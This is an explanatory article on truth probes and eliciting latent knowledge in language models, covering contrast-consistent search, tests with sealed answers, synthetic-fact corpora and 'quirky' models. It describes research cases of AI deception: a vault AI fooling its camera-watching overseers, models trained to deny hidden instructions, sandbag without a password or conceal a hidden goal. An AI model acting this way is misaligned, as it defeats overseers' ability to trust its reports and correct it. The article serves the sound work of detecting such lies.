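# Testing truth probes on seemingly unresolvable questions with hidden answers

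## Truth probes and questions that nobody can check

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word) and scores a statement as true or false. Researchers are interested in such probes because the text a model produces can differ from the information it carries. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this. A model that imitates human writing can reproduce human errors, and a model trained to give answers that people rate highly can learn to make errors that the raters miss. A score read from inside the model might avoid both problems. It would be most useful on questions that people cannot answer, but nobody can check whether the score is right on those questions. Researchers therefore test probes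 on substitute questions whose answers they know but withhold until the end of the test.

The probes are not yet dependable. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated four lie detectors, two of them probes of internal activity. On 31 models told to lie, all four detectors did better as the models became more capable. But both probes' performance dropped sharply on models trained to assert the opposite of a verified belief. Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

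### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Researchers usually read the activations at the last token of a statement, often the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.

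A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) defines the probe this way, after subtracting the average activations so that the sums centre on zero. The weights define a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the sum measures how far along that direction a statement lies. A candidate feature is a direction that might encode truth or something that usually agrees with truth.

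Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, with ties counting half. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the probe ranks three of the four true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates true from false very well but gives the false statements higher scores.

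### Probes from labelled statements

The direct way to find the weights is to collect statements that people already know to be true or false, label them, and fit the weights to the labels. Logistic regression starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the result as the direction.

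Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the two recipes on Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified claims about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95 percent accuracy, though the two sets of statements seem to share little apart from being true or false. When Marks and Tegmark added the difference-in-means direction to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false statements, the model's verdicts moved as much as 85 percent of the way to those it gave for true statements. The direction from logistic regression, fitted to the same data, moved them 33 percent of the way.

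They could also rule out that the probes just detect probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Truth and probability were negatively correlated across negated statements like this one, and probes trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on them.

Probes have still had trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier set of supervised probes, which were small neural networks, and got 81 to 83 percent accuracy on scientific facts but only 37 to 41 percent on negated versions of such facts. Poulis and colleagues traced part of the problem to the choice of layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on, but between layers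 4 and 10 it ranked their negations almost exactly backwards. Probes from the middle layers handled both. Transfer also weakened when a statement took several steps of counting or arithmetic to check, which is a bad sign for applying probes trained on easy questions to hard ones.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels have to come from people who know the answers. Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

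The procedure starts by writing each yes-no question out twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both versions, and the experimenter records the activations. Next comes normalization. Every "Yes" version differs from its partner in the final word, and a probe could latch on to that word and nothing else. So the experimenter subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No" version. The probe then assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each version, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible:

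(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the two numbers should add up to 1. The second penalizes indecision, since one of them should be close to 0.

Suppose the cat question gets p⁺ = 0.7 and p⁻ = 0.4 early in training. The first term, which measures inconsistency, is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, and the second, which measures indecision, is 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 0.17. If training moves the pair to 0.95 and 0.05, the first term becomes zero and the total drops to 0.0025. Both terms are necessary. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent, but its indecision term is 0.25. If it answers 0 to everything, the indecision term is zero but the inconsistency term is 1. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which early in training is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65, a weak "yes".

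Swapping the numbers, so that p⁺ = 0.05 and p⁻ = 0.95, leaves the total at 0.0025. The method therefore separates statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labeling the groups on each test set and kept the more accurate one, which requires one bit of information from the correct answers. The formula also rewards extreme probabilities. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent probabilities for a statement and its negation, but the probe can lower its loss by reporting 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is. A CCS score can at best classify a statement as true or false, and should not be read as a degree of confidence.

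Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions, including ones on the sentiment of film reviews and common-sense reasoning. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 percent over five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7 percent. In one model, adding a prefix of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent but did not reduce that of CCS. This was the most suggestive result, because it hinted that the probe was detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give.

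Attempts to replicate CCS's results have had mixed success. Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. The probes had low loss but were no more accurate than chance, because they had learned which sentence contained the negation despite the normalization. Marks and Tegmark also paired statements with their opposites, and their CCS probes transferred well in the larger LLaMA-2 models. Label-free work has since moved beyond probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an algorithm that elicits skills from a model without human labels and is competitive with training on such labels, including on questions about common misconceptions.

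### Why several features fit equally well

A probe with excellent scores may be measuring something other than whether a statement is true, such as whether experts agree with it, whether a human rater would accept it, or whether the text's author would say it. For "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", the answer to all four questions is no, and the four answers also match for nearly every other statement uncontroversial enough to go into a training set. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes the general point that when two labels agree on every training example, fitting a probe to one is the same computation as fitting it to the other, so the result cannot show which label the probe measures. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

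Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Levinstein and Herrmann found "Humans have five senses" labeled as true in a published set of scientific facts. A probe that tracked the contents of textbooks would score better on such an item than one that tracked the truth.

Dropping the labels does not help. Experts who accept a statement reject its negation, so expert consensus satisfies the CCS formula about as well as truth does, and so do the verdicts of raters and authors. (There is also a proof that quite arbitrary features can reach a low loss.)

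Experiments give some support to the rival explanation, the author's view. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 model and then told the model that it was opposite day. After a few example exchanges, false answers scored higher on the direction than true ones. They then refitted the direction with opposite-day examples included and replayed an old conversation about machine consciousness. This time, scores for general science questions held steady, but scores flipped for questions like "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). We would expect this pattern if the direction partly tracked the role the model was playing.

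Other evidence points the other way. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, including Darwin. They then probed it on claims that people of the period believed but that are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, even though the model spoke in character. How much a probe's score reflects the supposed author seems to depend on the model and on how it comes to take on the role.

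### Narrowing the candidates, then choosing

One proposal is to list several candidate features with a label-free search, then pick out the right one with trusted labels, the few true/false answers that people can vouch for. The aim is to keep the number of candidates small. Only a handful of features may behave like truth, because tracking whether a passage is accurate or what people in general would say helps a model predict text, while constantly tracking whether one particular celebrity would agree helps little. One well-chosen label could decide between two candidates, and ten could narrow 1,024 to one if each eliminated half of those remaining.

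*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) showed that the general idea works in ordinary machine learning. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background fit the photographs equally well. The method trains several rules at once to fit the labelled photographs while disagreeing as much as possible on unlabelled ones, then selects the photographs with the most disagreement for labelling. In experiments where the misleading cue always matched the label, the method did better with four labels chosen this way than two standard methods did with 128.

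Anybody can label a cow in the desert, but the statements needed to test a truth probe can be harder to label. Many common misconceptions can separate truth from the opinion of ordinary raters, because the raters get them wrong and experts get them right. Separating truth from expert consensus requires a statement that experts are wrong about now, and if the trusted labels come from experts, the label for that statement will match the consensus instead of the truth. Old errors help only a little. For example, the claim about the aether separates truth from the consensus of Darwin's day, but not from today's.

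Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a method similar to the proposal. They used unlabelled hard questions to find the concepts that stand out most in a model, and labelled easy questions to rule out the irrelevant ones. Combining the two sometimes worked better than using either alone, but not reliably.

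### Four kinds of unresolvable question

A question is unresolvable if nobody can currently obtain an accepted answer to it. Questions can be unresolvable for different reasons, and the answer a good probe should give depends on the reason. Levinstein and Herrmann list several debatable statements that they could not have labelled for training, and these statements cover four cases.

Sometimes a question has an answer, but the evidence is not yet available. "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase" becomes a question of this kind once somebody names a state and a year for which statisticians have not yet published the figures. Researchers can check a probe's verdict when the figures come out.

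In other cases the evidence is lost for good. Either ambition drove Caesar to invade Gaul or it did not, but whatever could have settled the question was very probably lost when he and the people who knew him died. The probe should still classify the claim as true or false, though nobody will ever be able to check its answer.

People dispute whether there is any fact of the matter about "We are morally responsible for our choices". Some philosophers hold that the statement is simply true or false, and others that it expresses an attitude or depends on a convention. The dispute therefore extends to what a correct probe output would be, and anyone who treated a confident score as correct would be taking a side.

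Finally, there may be no fact to check. "France is hexagonal" is accurate enough for a rough sketch but not for a land survey, and more measurement would not settle whether it is true, because the sentence doesn't specify how close to a hexagon is close enough. A good probe should report neither true nor false for such a sentence. Some probes can do this, such as those in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which have a third label, "neither". CCS cannot, because it penalizes indecision, which amounts to assuming that every statement is either true or false.

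### Proxy questions

None of these questions has an answer key, so experimenters use proxy questions. A proxy question has a hidden answer, which the experimenter knows but withholds from the method under test and uses only for the final scoring. Canavan and colleagues, for example, let their methods learn from unlabelled hard problems and labelled easy ones, and used the correct answers to a separate set of hard problems only to grade the results. They note that nobody would have such answers for real tasks beyond human ability.

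The original CCS experiments were also proxy tests, except for the one bit of information used to decide which group was the true one. CCS was trained without labels, and Burns and colleagues measured its 71.2 percent accuracy against answers they already had. But most people can tell whether a film review is favourable, so a probe for what a human would say could have scored the same. A proxy test can distinguish such a probe from a truth probe only if it includes questions that people would get wrong and whose answers the experimenter knows.

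## What a test with hidden answers can and cannot establish

The problem of telling a truth probe from a probe for human judgement is older than CCS. A year earlier, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out a general version of it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery while people watch through a camera. The system's predictor takes the camera's recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. A predictor that gets the video right in such a case has probably computed what happens to the diamond, so its activations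 contain that information even though it is missing from the video.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truth probe is a very simple reporter. People could train the reporter on cases where they are sure what happened, then use it on cases they cannot follow. This is called easy-to-hard generalization.

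Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude. If the theft is too subtle for people to notice, the translator reports it and the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. But the training set contains only cases that people understand, where the two give identical answers, so the labels don't favour the translator. Labelling mistakes even favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

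Christiano and colleagues consider one remedy that is close to a test with hidden answers. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label exposes a reporter that imitates this observer, but not one that checks all hundred flaws, as an ideal human observer would. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Hidden answers can therefore rule out imitation of people who know less than the person holding the answers, but not imitation of the best human judgement.

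Another remedy is to prefer simple reporters, since simulating a person sounds harder than looking something up. Christiano and colleagues reply that the lookup could be harder if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, for example as individual atoms. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person by itself, but a language model trained on human writing may already compute what people would conclude, and then the probe only has to read off the result.

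These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method once they find one plausible scenario in which it fails, so their examples show that a human simulator could emerge but not how often one would.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into theorems about systems trained on an evaluator's feedback. One theorem covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes, meaning that the system's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Every system that earns the highest possible reward then gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own. An engineer who always overlooks the same type of bug makes learnable mistakes, but an engineer who mislabels one program in ten at random does not, because the label for any given program is still probably right.

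Their other theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training procedure doesn't favor any of the systems that do equally well, it may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. Despite the paper's title, the theorem shows only that such a procedure can't guarantee an honest system, though it could still produce one. The theorem wouldn't apply to a procedure that reliably favored honest systems, but Friedl and colleagues do not offer one.

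### Arbitrary features and the CCS formula

Burns and colleagues hoped that consistency could replace labels, reasoning that few features in a model other than truth would be consistent across negations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS formula does not single out truth.

Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let the probe output p⁺ = h for the "Yes" version and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" version. The CCS formula then becomes

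(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The first term is 0 because its two parts are equal, and the second is 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe's final answer, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is h. So a probe that sorts questions by their number of letters gets a perfect score.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, and a second theorem covers the values in between. Given any probe and any rule, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's verdict differs from the rule. The altered probe follows the rule everywhere and has the same loss. For example, the pair 0.7 and 0.4 becomes 0.3 and 0.6, and the inconsistency term is 0.01 both times. Farquhar and colleagues had to correct the indecision term first, because the original rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The original term is 0.4² = 0.16 before the change and 0.3² = 0.09 after. Their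 version squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.3 in both cases.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can compute them from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three models, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with two other label-free methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which divides the data into clusters.

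The first experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On film reviews in Chinchilla, all three methods fell to 50 percent accuracy at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by their last word with 100 percent accuracy. These probes must have responded to combinations, such as "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed". Both versions of each question ended in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would have scored them alike and been penalised by the consistency term.

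The next experiment replaced the random words with an opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again assigned at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They look like human simulators, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

A third experiment avoided that problem by never stating Alice's view of the text in question. In the prompt, Alice sorted texts by topic and was correct except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

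Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct answers were still in the activations and the label-free methods had picked out something else. CCS's consistency requirement seems to have contributed little, because CCS agreed with PCA, which ignores consistency, more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

The effects were weaker in a model trained to follow instructions. Alice's opinion had to appear five times before it clearly misled the probes, and her dislike of companies had no visible effect. Most models in use today have had such training, so the 2023 results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Canavan and colleagues have since used other methods to study misleading features.

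Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that only a few features behave like truth, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from tracking the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, the plan to list the candidate features and choose among them would require ruling out many more candidates.

### How many labels a choice takes

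Suppose a search produces two candidate features, one for truth and one for a rival, and they disagree on a share d of the checkable questions. An experimenter draws n of these questions at random and labels them. The labels can decide between the candidates only if at least one question is a point of disagreement. The chance that none is equals (1 − d)ⁿ, so a 95 percent chance of at least one requires

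n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d)

If the candidates disagree on 5 percent of questions, the test needs 59 labels. If they disagree on 1 percent, it needs 299, and on 0.1 percent, 2,995. The number needed is roughly 3/d, where d is the fraction of questions on which the candidates disagree.

The number of rivals matters much less. The chance of missing at least one rival is at most the number of rivals multiplied by the chance of missing a given one. With a million rivals, each of which disagrees with truth on 5 percent of questions, 328 correct labels bring this limit down to 5 percent. The proposal could therefore work even with many rivals. Rivals that almost never disagree with truth on checkable questions are a bigger obstacle.

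These figures are for a truth candidate that is right about every labelled question. A real one will make mistakes, so a single label cannot eliminate it or its rival. The experimenter has to compare how many labelled questions each gets right, which takes more labels.

This also depends on the labels being correct where the candidates disagree. If the rival is expert consensus and the labels come from the same experts, every disagreement counts in favour of the rival. The table gives the chance of choosing the truth feature when d is 5 percent, assuming a coin toss decides if the candidates agree on every labelled question.

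| Number of labels | Labels are correct | Labels follow the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 30% |
| 30 | 89% | 11% |
| 59 | 98% | 2% |

Extra labels from the experts make the wrong choice more certain, the same effect as in Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable mistakes. Unpredictable errors do much less harm. If three labels fall on points of disagreement and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being correct, the majority favours the truth feature 97 percent of the time. A few labels from a source that does not share the consensus's errors, such as a later measurement or the person who operated the vault, are therefore better than thousands from the same experts.

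### A protocol with sealed answers

A sound test keeps the hidden answers out of every decision about the probe. Someone who isn't building the probe collects and seals the answers. The builders then fit their candidate features, using unlabelled questions and any labelled data the rules allow, and select one candidate with the trusted labels. Next, they freeze everything that could affect the result: the weights, layer, prompt wording, cut-off score, and which end of the direction counts as true. They open the answers only after this, and score the probe once.

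Even small choices in building a probe can let the hidden answers influence it. Farquhar and colleagues tried different prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The label-free methods were more accurate when the prompt told Chinchilla to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. A researcher who tried several wordings and kept the one with the best test score would be using the hidden answers to build the probe. That score could also be high by luck. If 100 probes guess independently on 100 yes-no questions, the best of them will typically get about 62 right.

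A single overall score can also hide what the probe measures. If the consensus is wrong on 50 of 1,000 hidden answers, a probe that perfectly predicts consensus is 95 percent accurate overall but gets all 50 wrong. The experimenter should therefore report accuracy on those 50 separately. So few questions give only a rough estimate. If a probe gets 40 of the 50 right, its accuracy is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 67 to 89 percent.

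One comparison that helps to interpret the score is a probe with random, untrained weights. It should score about 50 percent, but it can score higher if the experimenter uses the answers to decide which end of the probe's direction means "true", as Farquhar and colleagues did for all their label-free probes.

The probe can also be compared with simply asking the model the question. If the probe does no better, reading the activations adds nothing on these questions.

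The last is a fully supervised probe, which is trained on correct labels for questions of the same kind as those in the test. It shows whether the activations contain the answers in a form that a linear probe can read. On one topic-sorting task, for example, Farquhar and colleagues' label-free methods were near chance on the model T5-11B, but logistic regression solved it, so the label-free methods had failed to find answers that were in the activations. If logistic regression had also failed, the model might not have had the answers. The supervised probe should also be tested on questions it wasn't trained on. Farquhar and colleagues reported its accuracy on its own training data, which overstates how well a linear probe can do.

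### Anthropic's honesty study

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) applied much of this protocol at Anthropic in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They defined a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and looked for methods that could detect lies in statements that nobody can check. Their main rule barred task-specific supervision, which meant any labels, demonstrations or other help that required understanding the test situations. Methods could still use labelled data on unrelated matters, such as generic true and false facts.

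The tests covered five situations. In one, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny that it had received any. The researchers could tell whether a denial was honest, but someone unable to read the cipher could not. A second model used its full ability on mathematics problems only when the prompt contained a password, and a third pursued a hidden goal and denied it. The other two situations used Claude Sonnet 3.7 without extra training. It gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to intend harm, and made false statements when playing a role that called for them, such as a campaign worker.

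Prompting was hard to beat. Asking each model whether a transcript of its own answers contained false statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method raised this to 0.88 by training the models on general examples of honesty and then adding a prompt that encouraged honesty.

Truth probes did poorly in preliminary tests. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Claude Haiku 3.5 using examples that instructed the model to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on lies told in role-play. Probes built with an earlier method had an AUROC of 0.696, although other researchers had reported 0.964 with that method on Llama 3.3 70B. Reading only the last token and trying different layers and settings raised the AUROC to 0.816, but this was the best of many attempts on the test data, and freezing the probe would prevent that kind of selection. Probes also transferred poorly to the model with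 the hidden goal, and the researchers dropped them without running them in all five situations. They caution that more development might improve the results.

The hidden answers also had weaknesses. For four of the five situations, a Claude model with extra information about the situation decided which responses were lies. In the role-playing test, this judge was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had also produced the responses and classified them in the prompting baseline. Any errors it made both as judge and as classifier would have made prompting look more accurate than it was, much as labels based on consensus favour a probe that detects consensus.

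It was also hard to establish what the models believed. The researchers knew the right answers to the mathematics problems, but had to infer whether the password-locked model knew them too. When they let the model continue the conversation, it conceded an error after 77 percent of its wrong solutions, but also after 40 percent of its correct ones. A test of truth instead of lying can be labeled without knowing what the model believes, because the hidden answer is a fact about the world. But the model's beliefs still matter for interpreting the probe's errors, since the model may not have known the answer.

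### From proxy questions to unresolvable ones

Even if a frozen probe passes a well-run test, including on the questions where consensus is wrong, applying it to unresolvable questions still requires assuming that the feature that tracked truth on the proxy questions also tracks truth on the unresolvable ones.

This assumption can fail in several ways. The model may not have worked out an answer to the unresolvable question, but the probe will still produce a score. The model may encode the answer along a different direction from the one the probe reads. Christiano and colleagues also worry that a model's concepts may not match human ones neatly, so that nothing inside it corresponds to the question as people mean it. Or the probe may have been reading another feature that matched truth throughout the test but differs from it on the new questions.

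The label arithmetic cannot exclude this last possibility. If two features agree on 299 randomly drawn proxy questions, the experimenter can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on at most 1 percent of such questions. That limit applies only to the population of questions sampled. In the vault example, the translator and the simulator agree on every training case but disagree on every undetectable theft.

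Directly testing the assumption that results on proxy questions carry over to unresolvable ones would require answers to the unresolvable ones. Experimenters can instead make the proxy questions more like the unresolvable ones, then judge whether the remaining differences matter. Bad results are easier to generalize than good ones. If a probe follows the consensus whenever the consensus is known to be wrong, there is little reason to trust it on questions nobody can answer.

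## Synthetic worlds and fictional facts

An experimenter who invents the facts has the answer key from the start. The invention can be as small as a list of a few hundred names and attributes, or as large as 40,000 fake documents about a referendum that went the other way. In some of these experiments the model has learned the right answers, and in others the experimenter has deliberately taught it wrong ones, so the same probe score can mean different things. (Researchers also use fictional statements as test items with no truth value, which is a separate matter.)

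### A corpus with invented facts

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, wanted to know why language models develop a truth direction. They trained very small models on a corpus in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and that subject's attribute. Suppose the subjects are people, the attributes are jobs, and the experimenter has decided that Dana is a carpenter and Omar is a baker. A true text reads "Dana carpenter Omar baker". In a false text, both jobs are chosen at random. The experimenter also sets the share of true texts, ρ.

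The two halves of a text are therefore either both right or both random. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that ordinary writing has a weaker version of this pattern, with falsehoods clustering near other falsehoods. Their evidence comes from news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2 percent of the events did not happen, and pairs of such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence because an article can accurately report that a meeting did not take place.

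In the invented corpus, at least, the pattern rewards a model for noticing errors. After "Dana carpenter Omar", the model can confidently predict "baker". After "Dana plumber Omar", the last word could be anything, and a confident prediction would usually be wrong. If there are many possible attributes, telling the two cases apart lowers the model's average loss on the last token by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

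bits. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

The simplest model has one layer, which adds up a contribution from each token it has read. In training, a subject comes to contribute the attribute that the model has memorized for it, minus the subject itself. An attribute contributes the subject it belongs to, minus the attribute itself. If these contributions are equally large, "Dana carpenter" gives

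(carpenter − Dana) + (Dana − carpenter) = 0

If Lee is the plumber, "Dana plumber" gives

(carpenter − Dana) + (Lee − plumber)

and nothing cancels. A false pair thus leaves the model with a longer vector of activations.

Layer normalization then rescales every vector to a fixed length. Suppose that all texts share a component of size 1, and that each of the four leftover terms also has size 1. After a true pair, the vector consists only of the shared component, which keeps its size. After a false pair, the vector has length √5, or about 2.24, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the shared component to 0.45. The evidence about the next attribute shrinks by the same factor, which correctly makes the model's prediction less confident.

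Normalization also allows a linear probe to detect truth. Before normalization, the shared component is equally large in true and false texts, and the leftover terms point in a different direction for every false pair. After normalization, the size of the shared component separates true texts from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalization, their simplified model has no linear separator at the attribute token. In a one-layer model with all its parameters trained, probes did no better than guessing before normalization but worked after it.

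The fully trained model developed the truth direction only when some training texts were false. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99 percent true texts, it memorized the list within about 1,000 training batches, then for a long time predicted the memorized attribute even after a false pair. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or around a million texts. It appeared later with 99.9 percent true texts and never with 100 percent. A simpler version of the model developed the direction from true texts alone, but its attention was fixed so that it always used the earlier tokens. When attention is trained instead, the model learns to ignore the first pair if that pair is never wrong.

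The pattern also held for small models trained on pairs of English sentences about real people and places, where both sentences were true or both were false. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a full-sized model, Llama 3 8B, by giving it two false sentences before a factual one. The probability of the correct last word was 4.55 times lower than after two true sentences. Adding the true-minus-false direction to the activations tended to raise that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible origin of truth directions and probably not the only one.

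The design scores a probe against the experimenter's list. The model has memorized that list almost perfectly, so the score cannot distinguish a probe that tracks the world from one that tracks the model's beliefs. A probe for what most of the training text agrees on would also do equally well, because the true attribute is by definition the one that most often follows the subject. So would a probe for whether the source is reliable, because the two halves of each text are either both right or both random. If real truth directions arise in this way, we should expect them to classify widespread errors as true and to vary with who seems to be speaking.

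### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Another design uses real facts and makes the model's answers wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" is. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For "12 + 34 = 56", the model should answer "False" as Alice and "True" as Bob. In a geography task, Bob's answer to whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere depends on whether it lies east of Greenwich. They trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 such tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

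The probe learns only from Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same. On Bob's prompts, the two can differ. In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They counted a sum as harder when the smaller of its two numbers was larger, and a question about a city as harder when the city had fewer people.

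They reported the result as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and scored by AUROC against the correct answers. It averaged 0.53 on the hard questions, so Bob's answers carried almost no information about the truth. The ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. The best method that learned only from Alice's easy questions was logistic regression on contrast pairs, in which the probe is given each question with both possible answers attached. It scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, recovering 75 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. It recovered 89 percent when the difficulty did not change between training and testing.

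These figures depend on which layer the probe reads. In Bob's prompts, middle-layer probes mostly predicted the correct answer, but some later-layer probes predicted Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95 percent of its advantage at the best layer. They measured this on the same kind of questions the probe was trained on, so they did not use the hidden answers to Bob's prompts to choose the layer.

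Fitting label-free methods on unlabelled questions did not improve their results. CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when fitted on all the questions, including Bob's, even though the experimenters used correct labels to decide which end of its direction meant "true". The drop may have occurred because Bob's answers satisfy the CCS formula about as well as the correct ones do. CCS was also sensitive to wording. In Mistral 7B, replacing one fixed question format with a mixture of at least ten reduced its recovery from 67 percent to about zero, while the best supervised method's recovery fell only from 87 to 83 percent.

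The hidden answers here are facts about the world, and the experiment assumes that the model still represents the right answer when it answers for Bob. This is reasonable, because a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts found the answers nearly as well as one trained on Alice's. The design again scores the probe on what is true and what the model believes without separating the two, but this time the model's output disagrees with both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe can detect more than the answer the model is about to give.

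This result is much weaker evidence about questions nobody can answer. Mallen and colleagues had taught each model the correct answers to this type of question under Alice's name, at every level of difficulty, so the knowledge the probe recovered may partly come from that training. The models also had a reason to keep the truth available, because they needed it whenever Alice's name appeared. Probes did far worse on Cooney's models, which had learned to assert the opposite of a verified belief. People also know the answers to all the questions, so a probe that detected expert opinion would have passed.

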